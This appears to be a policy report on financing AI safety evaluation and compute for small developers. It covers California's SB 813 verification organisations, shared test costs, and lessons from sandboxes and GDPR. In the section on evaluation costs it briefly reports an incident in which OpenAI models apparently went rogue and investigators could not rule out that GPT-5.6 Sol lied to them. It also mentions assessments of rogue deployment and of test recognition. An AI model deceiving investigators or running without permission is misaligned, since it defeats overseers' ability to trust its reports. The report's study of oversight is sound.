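The agency's report proposes to fund CalCompute through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent verification organisations (IVOs), the outside assessors that California will designate under its 2026 law SB 813. The surcharge rate and the total fees are not known. If, for example, IVOs assessed 20 models a year for $400,000 each, close to the top of The Future Society's range for external evaluation, they would collect $8 million, and a 10% surcharge would raise $800,000.

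That would pay for 400,000 chip-hours a year, or 46 chips running continuously, which is enough for about 36 virus evaluations like the one above or two investigations the size of the Hugging Face one. The surcharge would take 500 years to raise the $400 million behind Empire AI. It could pay for a useful amount of testing, but a training cluster needs money from the state budget or donors.

The surcharge would also be a new fixed cost. A developer with $20 million in sales would pay the same $40,000 as Google for a similar assessment, and would gain overall only if it received more than 20,000 chip-hours in return. The legislature could easily avoid this by waiving the surcharge for small firms. The waiver would cost the fund very little and, unlike an exemption from testing, would leave every safety duty in place.

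Timing is harder to fix. The state has until 1 January 2028 to certify the first IVOs, according to The Next Web, so the surcharge may raise almost nothing before then. The surcharge also works only if developers have to hire an IVO. If verification stayed voluntary, developers could avoid the surcharge by skipping verification, which the state wants to encourage. Opponents might also argue that the charge is legally a tax, because it would fund a public service rather than the cost of supervising the developers who pay it. A tax needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of the California legislature.

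### Conditions on access

The operator of a public cluster can decide who uses it and on what terms, which gives the state some influence over developers that its laws barely regulate. SB 53 doesn't require a small frontier developer to assess whether its model could help someone build a weapon, but CalCompute could ask for that assessment in exchange for computing time.

The operator of a public computing programme could check who the applicant is and who owns the company before granting computing time. It would also know how much computing each project had used, because its own software assigns the chips. Multiplying the chip-hours by the chips' top speed gives an upper limit on the training operations, so a developer could not hide a run above 10^25 operations on that machine. Regulators usually have to rely on the developer's own figure. The operator could also require safety tests before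 the developer copied the finished weights to another computer.

SB 1047 would have required operators of very large clusters to check the identity of any customer who bought enough computing to train a model the bill covered. The veto ended that plan for commercial operators, but a public operator could adopt the same checks in its terms of use without a new law.

Conditions should depend on the size of the project, since nobody needs a biological weapons test from a professor who removes noise from images. The thresholds already in use suggest one possible scale:

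| Chip-hours | Approximate operations | Possible conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Under 70,000 | Below 10^23 | Proof of identity and a description of the project |
| 70,000 to 7 million | 10^23 to 10^25 | The same, plus a record of training operations and tests for obvious misuse |
| Over 7 million | Above 10^25 | The same, plus a full risk assessment before the weights leave, and incident reports |

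The top row would add a lot of work in California but little in Europe, where a developer that already had to meet Article 55 could submit the same risk assessment to the cluster's operator.

The main limit on these conditions is that a developer will refuse them if they cost more than the free computing is worth to it. A fast-lane grant is worth $100,000 at $2 per chip-hour, while The Future Society's lowest estimate for a proper set of internal tests is roughly $400,000. Full testing is therefore a realistic condition only for grants above about 200,000 chip-hours. If an operator demanded it for smaller grants, careful firms would rent chips elsewhere. The operator could demand more if it supplied testers as well as chips.

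Access conditions on public computing can make honest small developers more careful, but they can't replace duties that apply to everyone. Somebody who wanted to strip the safeguards from an open model would not apply to a university for computing, because they could do it cheaply on rented chips without answering any questions. The conditions also stop working once the weights leave the cluster, because the developer or anyone it shares them with can then retrain the model.

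Keeping the weights on the cluster would solve that problem and might help with security, which small developers find hard to afford. One team of guards and engineers could protect several companies' models. But a typical academic cluster is a bad place to keep them, because hundreds of students and researchers log in from many institutions. The state would have to build a separate, closed section and vet its staff, which would make the cluster more expensive and less open to the community groups that CalCompute's supporters want to serve.

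One objection to giving a single public body this much control is that the officials who allocate computing time could favour well-connected laboratories, or use safety conditions to keep out a project they disliked for other reasons. The non-profit CalCompute raises a similar concern in the questions for its report, which include how to keep control of critical computing from passing to a small group. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help. So would having outside specialists judge the safety tests, since few university computing staff could tell whether a model's answers about growing a virus were correct.

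## Can small developers share the cost of independent evaluation?

Small developers can share a good part of the cost of independent evaluation, because many companies can use the same test questions, testing software and evaluator's security staff. But someone still has to run the tests on each new model and interpret the results. Few people can do that well, and the largest laboratories now host some of them on site for weeks or months. In September 2026 California passed two laws under which the state will identify outside assessors it considers competent, but neither helps a small developer pay for one.

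### What an outside evaluator does

Evaluators need access to the model they test. When METR, an American non-profit that studies advanced AI agents, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided the finished model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the refusals that can hide a model's abilities. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw reasoning and updated its answers to a questionnaire on risk, according to METR (2026). METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's published account.

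An evaluator can also review a developer's own risk assessment. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on models automating AI research, and issued an updated review when Anthropic planned changes to the report. This kind of review requires expert readers and access to confidential documents, but little computing.

Embedded assessors go further and work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can cause harm inside a company long before release, and that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. As an evaluator, Apollo would gain work from this, but its argument is sound. Part of the bill should probably be smaller for a small developer, since an outsider needs less time to understand a twelve-person company's procedures than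 OpenAI's. Testing the model itself would take just as long.

California and Illinois use "audit" differently, to mean checking whether a developer's internal controls comply with state law. An accounting firm could learn to do much of that, but it could not judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus is correct.

### What several developers can share

The twelve-person developer wants to know whether its model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The test tasks and the comparison trial with human novices have to exist before any model can be tested, and neither depends on whose model is being tested.

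The testing software is also reusable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, publishes its testing program, Inspect, for free. Inspect gives a model the tasks and any tools it needs, records each attempt and scores the answers. It works with models from many developers.

Suppose three biologists spend six months on the tasks. The Future Society's estimate implies a salary cost of about €290,000 per person per year, so their time costs €435,000. With another €165,000 for the trial with novices, the shared cost F comes to €600,000. Each model then needs two specialists for three months, plus about €20,000 of computing, so the cost per model V is €165,000. These are assumptions, though V falls inside The Future Society's range for external evaluation, €100,000 to €410,000. If n developers use the same test, each pays

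F/n + V

| Developers sharing the test | Cost to each |
|---|---|
| 1 | €765,000 |
| 2 | €465,000 |
| 5 | €285,000 |
| 10 | €225,000 |
| 20 | €195,000 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few users. Sharing among five developers cuts each one's bill by 63%, and adding another fifteen saves each only €90,000 more. However many developers share, the bill for each can't fall below V. For a small European laboratory whose model cost about $16 million to build, sharing with four others would cut the cost of this evaluation from roughly 5% of that budget to 2%.

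V covers the work that specialists must repeat for each model. They have to draw out the model's best performance, check the grading, look for signs that it recognised the test, and try to break its safeguards. They may also find that an old test no longer works. When METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on Time Horizon 1.1, its existing suite of software tasks, the measurement depended heavily on how METR chose to handle the results. Reusing the suite saved METR from writing new tasks, but the result was hard to interpret. Tests also stop being useful when the questions leak into training data or when every model scores near the top. If that happens within a year, and only two small developers need the test in that time, n is 2.

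Questionnaires stay useful longer. METR's *Why donate?* describes a pilot assessment of rogue deployment (AI agents running inside a company without its permission) in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. OpenAI updated the questionnaire from this pilot for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. A small developer could fill in the same questionnaire, and an evaluator who had read the four companies' answers would know which of the small developer's were unusual.

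Developers can also rely on findings about other developers' models. If an evaluator has found that a strong model gives novices little help with a virus, a weaker model trained on similar data probably gives no more. But "weaker" usually refers to general ability, and a model with mediocre overall scores can still be good at biology if its developer trained it on biology papers. Small developers often specialise. A short screening test in each risk area would catch many such cases while costing far less than V. This approach also depends on evaluators publishing their findings, and non-disclosure agreements keep some of the most useful ones private.

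Evaluators have fixed costs, mainly security. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR access key for public models and used a substantial amount of credits, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near misses and raised its security spending. One evaluator's defences can protect many clients' secrets, so a small developer doesn't have to pay for that protection alone, but a break-in would expose all those clients at once.

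### What evaluation costs

Few evaluators publish prices. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. That is two person-years, or about €580,000 at The Future Society's rate, excluding computing costs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which OpenAI pays for the computing but Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no payment, so Transluce's funders pay for the staff.

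Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks and tests AI models, reports receiving $600,000 for computing from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in July 2026, followed by $22.7 million in general support in October. Epoch does a lot of research besides testing, so the computing grant is a better guide to the cost of an evaluation programme than the larger sum. Even $600,000 would be a large expense for a company of twelve people.

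The best-documented cost is that of the Hugging Face inquiry. Researchers from METR and the non-profit Redwood Research used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, the company under investigation (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*). The work took six days instead of the planned two, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). If spending was even, the planned two days would have cost about $133,000, and a fixed grant of that size would have run out with two thirds of the work undone. OpenAI could also have stopped providing credits.

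The investigators also depended on OpenAI for the model that read the records, GPT-5.6 Sol. A version of that model had taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. Perrigo reports that they warned this could weaken the investigation. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report for METR, called the effort a "slop-vestigation" because AI did so much of the reading. An independent fund could have paid for another company's model to read the same records, so that the investigators could compare the two accounts.

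A small developer could not make a gift of that size. For a firm with $20 million in annual revenue, $400,000 is 2% of the total, and the firm would probably have to buy the credits from a competitor with better models. But serious incidents are rare, so developers could insure against them. If one developer in twenty needed such an investigation each year, a common fund could cover it for $20,000 per developer per year.

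### What the law requires

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to write the application rules, the criteria and the procedure for suspending an IVO by 1 January 2028. The text sets no date for the first designation, although news reports have described the January deadline as one for certifying IVOs. Small developers may therefore have nobody to hire under the scheme until well into 2028.

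An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result. The IVO must be free of the company's control and must report each year any funding changes that bear on its independence. The grounds the agency must consider for suspending an IVO include cybersecurity lapses. The agency must also avoid duplicate work where practicable, for instance by accepting audits prepared for similar requirements. That clause could let one assessment serve several purposes, but it covers only the requirements of its own section, which mostly concern assessors, so its value to developers is unclear.

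SB 813 states outright that nobody has to hire an IVO. It adds that an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant in a lawsuit over harm but does not settle it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier draft under which a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a designated body had certified its model. Legislators dropped that presumption, along with a planned commission and its power to charge fees. Losing the presumption removed the main commercial reason for a small developer to pay for certification before customers or regulators ask for it.

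Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that AB 1405 requires the agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting covered audits from that date. The law also sets standards for auditors' independence and transparency, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls needed to comply with state law, so a laboratory test of a model's knowledge of viruses may not count as one. A 2025 California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis describes what appears to be an earlier version of the bill, which capped enrolment fees at the cost of running the scheme. That limit is sensible if the state wants small evaluators to register.

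OpenAI supported both bills, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them. It said that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, which could fragment regulation. That is a fair concern for auditors, who may need to register separately in each state and would pass the cost on to clients. It matters less for developers while hiring an auditor remains optional.

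| Measure | Date | Who must use an outside assessor? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Published in July 2025 | Signatories of any size with a model with systemic risk, with exceptions |
| California SB 813 | Rules due by 1 January 2028 | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| California AB 1405 | Registry due by 1 January 2029 | Nobody, but auditors doing covered audits must register |

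The Illinois audits check compliance. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the California bill, lists what the auditor's report must contain, including whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations, and the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary, and the developer publishes a summary. California legislators removed a similar annual audit from a draft of SB 53. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes that the law as passed makes large developers disclose how much they involved outside evaluators.

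Small developers therefore have no audit duty in either state, but they may have one in Europe. Article 55 doesn't require an outside evaluator, but the safety chapter of the Code of Practice commits signatories to using qualified, independent evaluators before release, alongside their own tests. A signatory is exempt if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, which mainly helps companies with earlier models of their own. It is also exempt if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

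The Code's possible help with outside evaluators applies only after release, so a small signatory has to find the money for earlier tests elsewhere.

### Who should pay

A developer can pay its evaluator directly, as it would under SB 813. Donors can pay, as they mostly do for METR. Governments can test models at public expense, and a levy on all developers could finance a common fund.

| Who pays | Who could influence the evaluator | Who benefits without paying |
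|---|---|---|
| The developer | The client, through repeat work and access | Rivals that reuse a test one developer financed |
| Donors | Donors with money in AI companies | Every developer |
| The government | Ministers who favour a national company | Developers that use officials as free quality control |
| A levy on all developers | Large contributors, if they sit on its board | Firms outside the jurisdiction |

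#### The developer

SB 813's ban on fees tied to results removes the crudest conflict of interest, but an evaluator still knows it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard for evaluator independence, for missing several such pressures. For instance, its employment check overlooks pending job offers, and none of its rules can stop a company from using future access as leverage. These pressures are ordinary, although he uses an extreme invented example in which an evaluator assesses his sister's company while she offers him a job.

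Small developers can put less of this pressure on evaluators. An evaluator that earns $5 million a year can much more easily afford to lose a $200,000 client, which is 4% of its income, than a $2 million client. Access to a small developer is also less prestigious, so the threat of withholding it is weaker. Small developers are more likely to shop around for a lenient assessor, and SB 813 lets developers choose their assessor. Letting the state assign one from the list would solve this at little cost.

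Companies can also influence the terms of evaluations they don't pay for. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published, which is reasonable for a security hole. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI approve its assessors and request redactions, and bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can say publicly if these limits affected its conclusions, and OpenAI's safety committee will receive the full report. Small developers and their evaluators could save a good deal on legal fees by copying the better clauses into a standard contract.

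#### Donors

METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It does use "significant free tokens" from developers, which is the same kind of dependence as in the $400,000 inquiry. Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK AI Security Institute. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Disclosing large donors' holdings would answer most of this objection, though some donors would stop giving rather than disclose.

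Donations are best suited to shared work. A donor who pays for a test set and publishes it, or gives it to qualified evaluators, reduces F for every developer. No single developer has much reason to do this, because its rivals would benefit without paying. Donors have less reason to pay V for a commercial start-up that could raise its own money.

#### Government testing

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models under voluntary arrangements with developers, who do not pay them a fee. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies on safety, that both bodies had tested its models alongside METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model.

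Government testing is the option most independent of the developer, because officials have no contract to lose. But governments have interests of their own, such as wanting a national company to succeed or a foreign rival's model to fail. Testing is also voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the findings can stop submitting models, which gives institutes some reason to be tactful. A legal duty to submit models would remove that pressure.

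Neither institute has to accept a small developer's model. Their staff is limited, so they will sensibly choose the most capable models, and most small developers are behind the frontier. A newcomer that catches up may get a test if officials notice it in time. Free testing would also encourage developers to submit unfinished models and rely on officials to find the faults. To discourage this, an institute could test each model once for free and charge for repeat tests.

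Europe relies more on enforcement. The Commission set up the AI Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026. The panel can send a formal alert about a dangerous model, which allows the Commission to use its investigative powers. Developers can't arrange for the panel to test their models. The AI Office does pay METR to advise it on assessing loss-of-control risks, under a contract that provides a small part of METR's income.

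#### A levy

A levy proportional to revenue would put most of the cost on the companies that can afford it. Suppose a state wants a $10 million fund and the developers it covers together earn $100 billion a year. A firm with $20 million in sales would pay $2,000, compared with the $40,000 it could pay under a flat surcharge on IVO fees like the one proposed for CalCompute. The fund could then pay an evaluator chosen by a public body, so the developer would neither hire nor pay its own evaluator.

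In June 2026 Anthropic proposed something close to this. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, governments would fund evaluators or arrange "pooled funding" so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. A voluntary pool would struggle to attract contributors, because a firm that stayed out could still use any test the pool published. A compulsory pool would need a law, and large contributors would expect a say in how it spent their money. They shouldn't have a say in the choice of tests, since an established company could favour tests that its own models pass easily and newcomers find expensive.

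The levy or public money could sensibly pay for test sets, human comparison trials and incident investigations, where free-riding is worst. Developers would then pay for work on their own models, with a subsidy for small firms. On the figures above, a 50% subsidy on V would cost about €82,500 per model.

### Will small developers find an evaluator?

Small developers may find it harder to book evaluators than to pay them. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce starts in December and expects to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027.

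These are small organisations. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, who also do research. If they spent half their time on assessments, they could provide 12.5 person-years of work a year, enough for six projects the size of Apollo's. The largest developers could use all six.

Critics want the embedded projects to be larger. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers employee-level access, and that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but makes the same complaint, and notes that Anthropic had made a similar promise before Altman did. If both companies give evaluators all the access they ask for, the evaluators will need more staff to use it. That is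 probably good for safety, since these companies have the most dangerous models, but small developers will wait longer for evaluations.

Demand will grow for legal reasons too. Audits under Illinois law start in 2028. A draft federal bill that two members of Congress released in June 2026 would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed verification organisation twice a year. An expert interviewed by CIO Dive called California's laws a first step towards a system with more "required or expected audits". Customers may start to expect audits from small firms before any law requires them.

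Supply can also grow, but slowly. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", which was an exaggeration but close to the truth for frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a private market of for-profit and non-profit auditors with deep, secure access to companies' confidential information. Accounting firms could take on compliance work in that market, freeing specialists to test models. New specialists take years to train, and AI companies, governments and grant-makers all want to hire them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. By the time it was published, one of its thirteen writers had moved to Anthropic, another to the state's Office of Emergency Services and two to Coefficient Giving.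 The writers are policy experts, not testers, but the same employers compete for both.

Small developers can offer evaluators easier access in return for lower fees. A company of twelve can hand over the weights and training records and put an evaluator in direct contact with its engineers in an afternoon, without negotiating redactions. For a new evaluator trying to build a reputation, that is a better first project than six weeks under a large company's terms. An IVO that wants experience before 2028 might start with small developers at a discount, and a regulator could encourage this by counting the work towards designation.

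### Where a shortage weakens the duty

Pooling test sets and software passes all four checks, because each developer still has to assess the same risks by the same date. The shortage of evaluators is a bigger threat to the duties, and the Code of Practice contains no good solution to it.

The Code's exception for signatories that can't find an evaluator has no size limit, but in practice it will mostly apply to small developers. OpenAI has four assessors on its premises. If a start-up posts a public call for evaluators for 20 business days and gets no reply, it may release its model based on its own tests, as long as it allows for the uncertainty. If the same executive built the model and monitors its risks, as the Code permits at a small signatory, no independent person will have examined the model before release. The developer will have kept every commitment while being close to exempt.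 The AI Office could prevent this by keeping a list of available evaluators and paying one to step in when the call fails. It already has a contract with METR that it could use as a template.

Waiting for an evaluator is also expensive. A twelve-person company with an average salary of $200,000 a year spends $600,000 on salaries in three months, which is more than the price of any evaluation in the table above except the most expensive. A founder whose evaluator is busy until spring therefore has a strong reason to release first and test later. For such a company, a guaranteed testing date would be worth more than a discount. Public funders could buy a block of evaluators' time each year and reserve it for small developers.

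Penalties stay the same. The early draft of SB 813 included a presumption of reasonable care that would have made it harder for injured people to win damages from a certified developer. A small firm could have bought that protection from the most lenient assessor it could find. Under the final law, the firm can show a court the audit report, and the court can ask who wrote it, who paid for it and what it left out.

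## What happened when other fields helped small firms to comply?

Other fields have helped small firms meet costly duties without lowering the standard. The results are mostly encouraging, although few studies measured entry and fewer measured safety. British financial start-ups raised more money after joining a regulatory sandbox, at least by one count. Free safety visits to small American workplaces probably reduce injuries. Drug companies that follow a regulator's early advice win approval more often than those that don't. The EU's privacy law, by contrast, reached small firms years before much of the official help did. New apps and investment in young companies both fell around the time it took effect. The support measures for AI developers are too new to have results.

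### Financial start-ups in Britain

A company needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to sell most financial services in Britain, and investors may hesitate to fund a start-up that might never get it. The FCA announced the world's first regulatory sandbox in November 2015 and admitted the first group of firms a year later. Each firm received a restricted authorisation, tested its product on a limited number of customers for six months, and had a case officer to guide it through the rules. It could then apply for full authorisation.

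Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, tracked the money that 56 of these start-ups raised between 2014 and mid-2019. Because the FCA admitted firms in five groups, the researchers could compare start-ups already in the sandbox with those that joined later. All of them passed the FCA's selection, which removes much of the difference between chosen and rejected firms. Capital raised rose by about 15% after entry, or $700,000 on an average deal. The chance that a firm raised any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, from an average of 6.1%. A comparison with 158 similar firms that never joined gave nearly the same results.

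The 15% estimate depends on the unit used to count the money raised. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to every amount before taking logs. As a result, counting in thousands of dollars would give a different percentage from counting in millions. The researchers also tried methods designed for data with many zeros and still found a positive effect, so the direction of the result is better supported than its size.

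*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) studied the same scheme but concluded that the FCA mainly picked stronger firms. It matched each sandbox firm with one fast-growing start-up of the same age in the same industry. Sandbox firms had more employees and raised money more often than their matches, but they did no better after entering than before.

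| | Cornelli and colleagues | Hellmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox firms in the funding analysis | 56 | 38 |
| Firms compared with them | Later entrants, then 158 outsiders | 38 outsiders |
| Chance of raising money in a quarter, after entry | Up 3.1 percentage points | Down 1.4 points, which could easily be chance |

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Hellmann and colleagues studied so few firms that their estimate's margin of error runs from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 6. Their data are therefore consistent with a gain of 3 points, but not with a 50% increase, which is how Cornelli and colleagues describe their result. The firms in Hellmann and colleagues' study already raised money in almost 20% of quarters before entry, so a 50% increase would be a rise of about 10 points. Most likely, the sandbox gave a modest lift to firms that were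 already strong.

The FCA accepted only 22 of the 113 firms that applied between August 2021 and 2023, according to the ScaleUp Institute's *FCA Regulatory Sandbox* (2023). Comparing early and late entrants doesn't remove every effect of this selection, because the FCA may have admitted firms when they were ready to launch, which is also when they would have looked for money.

Cornelli and colleagues argue that the sandbox worked partly as a certificate of quality. The effect was strongest in the first two quarters and faded after about two years, and much of the new money came from investors who were based abroad or had never backed the firm before. Such a certificate is useful only while few firms have one, so if the FCA had admitted all 113 applicants, investors would have learned very little from a firm's admission.

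The benefit of advice doesn't shrink in the same way as more firms receive it. Chief executives with a background in financial law gained less from the sandbox, which suggests that case officers supplied knowledge that other founders lacked. Hellmann and colleagues also found that more new companies appeared in an industry two to three quarters after a firm from that industry entered the sandbox. They attribute this to imitation. Britain's first regulated crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online quizzes, and later platforms could expect the same treatment. But the FCA may have favoured industries that were about to grow, which could also explain the increase.

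An extra $700,000 would be 35% of the $2 million budget of the AI product start-up in the earlier worked example, but under 0.5% of the budget of a model developer spending $150 million. The later version of the first study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), adds that sandbox firms survived longer and patented more. None of this work measured whether customers lost less money to bad products, so it can't show whether the sandbox kept the FCA's standards intact.

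### Privacy rules that arrived before the help

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which controls how organisations use personal data, took effect in May 2018. The EU's guide for small businesses came out almost five years later, according to *EDPB Launches Data Protection Guide for Small Business* (2023), a notice from Malta's regulator, the IDPC. Some national regulators had offered guidance sooner. In *The Helsinki Statement on enhanced clarity, support and engagement* (2025), the European Data Protection Board, where national regulators coordinate, promised to make compliance easier for small organisations. This included ready-to-use templates, according to the National Law Review's *EDPB to Make Available New Tools and Undertake Initiatives* (2025).

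The most dramatic estimate of the effect comes from mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47%. The lost apps included some that would have become popular, since the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%.

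If founders can't tell in advance which products will succeed, compliance costs keep out some firms that would have done very well, even though the entry condition might suggest that these costs keep out only the weakest entrants.

The estimate of exits probably attributes too many of them to the GDPR. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google began removing outdated apps in 2018. More than 116,000 apps disappeared from its store on a single day almost two months before the law applied, while the number of apps in Apple's store barely changed that spring. Janßen and colleagues also had no unaffected group to compare with. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with 38% to 50% in six countries outside the EU. They interpreted this as evidence that the GDPR affected developers everywhere, but a worldwide clean-up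 by Google would produce the same pattern.

The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because entry also dropped by about half in Apple's store, where Google's policies can't be the reason. Something else could still have discouraged developers worldwide in 2018.

Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed. These shares count developers, not apps, and leave out anyone who had already quit. Even so, they suggest that the regulation drove out far fewer than a third of all apps. More than a third of the developers also complained that they didn't know the regulation's details, a problem that early guidance could have reduced.

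Investment in young companies fell too. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture deals from January 2014 to April 2019, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a press release from the association that publishes their journal. Monthly deals in the EU fell by 26% relative to the United States, and by 30% for ventures up to three years old. This comparison may overstate the loss, because each deal that moves from the EU to the United States widens the gap by two. But American companies with European users also had to obey the GDPR, which would make the gap smaller than the true effect.

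Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, used a tighter design, comparing industries that depend heavily on data with those that don't, in Europe and the United States, before and after the law. Funding rounds with American investors but no European ones fell by 19% in Europe's data-heavy industries, relative to the comparison industries. Foreign investors are probably the least able to judge how a regulator will treat a start-up, so this result fits the finding that Britain's sandbox attracted money from abroad by reducing that uncertainty.

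CNIL, France's data protection regulator, takes a calmer view. Its *GDPR* (2025), a paper written for an academic event, cites research in which technology firms' profits fell by only 2.1% and their sales did not fall. It accepts that large firms comply more easily than small ones. CNIL enforces the law, so it has an interest in low estimates, but its criticisms of the app study match Oxford's. It also argues that compliance can't be very expensive in a country where enforcement is weak. That is true of the average firm, but a careful start-up may still spend heavily while a careless rival ignores the law.

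None of these studies compares small firms that had official help with small firms that had none, so they can't show how much earlier help would have saved. Help would not have prevented every loss. Of the German developers who relied on advertising, 38% reported lower revenue, because the GDPR restricted the data they could use to target adverts. The law reduced the expected return R in the entry condition as well as raising the compliance cost C, and a template reduces only C.

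### Free safety visits to small workplaces

The United States has offered small employers free safety advice since 1975. A bakery with 20 workers can ask for a visit from a consultant at a state agency or university, who looks for hazards, takes air and noise samples if necessary, and explains how to fix any problems. The service is confidential and separate from enforcement, according to the *On-Site Consultation Program* page of the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA reports about 20,000 visits a year. The U.S. Department of Labor reports an average of nearly 24,000 a year over the past decade, 98% of them to sites with 250 or fewer employees.

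In return, OSHA requires the bakery's owner to agree to correct any serious hazard, and the consultant and the owner set a date for each correction. Under federal regulation 29 CFR 1908.6, the owner may limit the visit to one part of the building, but the consultant must still work with the owner to correct serious hazards found there. If the owner misses a deadline without an extension, the programme must tell the enforcement authority. An employer that keeps the agreement faces no fine or inspection, but must meet the same safety standard as a factory with 5,000 workers.

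To learn whether such visits reduce injuries, the Washington State Department of Labor and Industries compares workers' compensation claims at businesses that had a visit with claims at businesses that didn't. Claims usually fell after enforcement inspections at fixed sites, such as factories and shops. Some yearly analyses found no significant change at businesses that had only a consultation. When the department pooled data from 1999 to 2008, it found that inspections and consultations together reduced both the number and the cost of claims.

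Small numbers may explain why the yearly results are weaker. If a typical small firm has one claim a year and a consultation prevents one claim in five, researchers would need about 350 visited firms and 350 others to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A single year may not supply that many. More data also wouldn't correct for the fact that employers ask for consultations, and those who do were probably already trying to reduce injuries. The department is also evaluating its own service. Consultations probably help, but the evidence for inspections is stronger.

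The same separation would ease the conflict of interest in the EU's AI sandboxes. An AI Office advisory team separate from the staff who propose fines could give a small developer frank advice, on the condition that the developer fixed any serious problem before release. The confidentiality would need a limit, like the one American consultants have for imminent danger, meaning a hazard that could kill or badly injure someone at any moment. If the employer doesn't remove the hazard immediately, the consultant must warn the workers and notify the enforcement authority. A model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent would belong in that category.

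### Model plans for ammonia and chlorine

Under US clean air law, refrigerated warehouses, water treatment plants and other facilities that hold large amounts of a dangerous chemical must write a risk management plan. The rule applies from 10,000 pounds of ammonia or 2,500 pounds of chlorine, whatever the size of the company. A small town's water treatment plant can't easily hire an engineer to estimate how a gas cloud would spread, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published model plans and guidance for common processes in the late 1990s, before the first plans were due.

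The guidance turns most of the analysis into a calculation that an operator can do by hand. The operator of a cold store with 12,000 pounds of ammonia in its largest tank must assume that all of it escapes in ten minutes, or 1,200 pounds a minute. The rules specify the weather to assume, a light wind and stable air that disperses the gas slowly, and the concentration that counts as dangerous, 0.14 milligrams per litre for ammonia. The operator uses an EPA table to find how far the cloud would travel at that release rate, then counts the people who live within that distance. The model plan lists the usual hazards and precautions for ammonia refrigeration.

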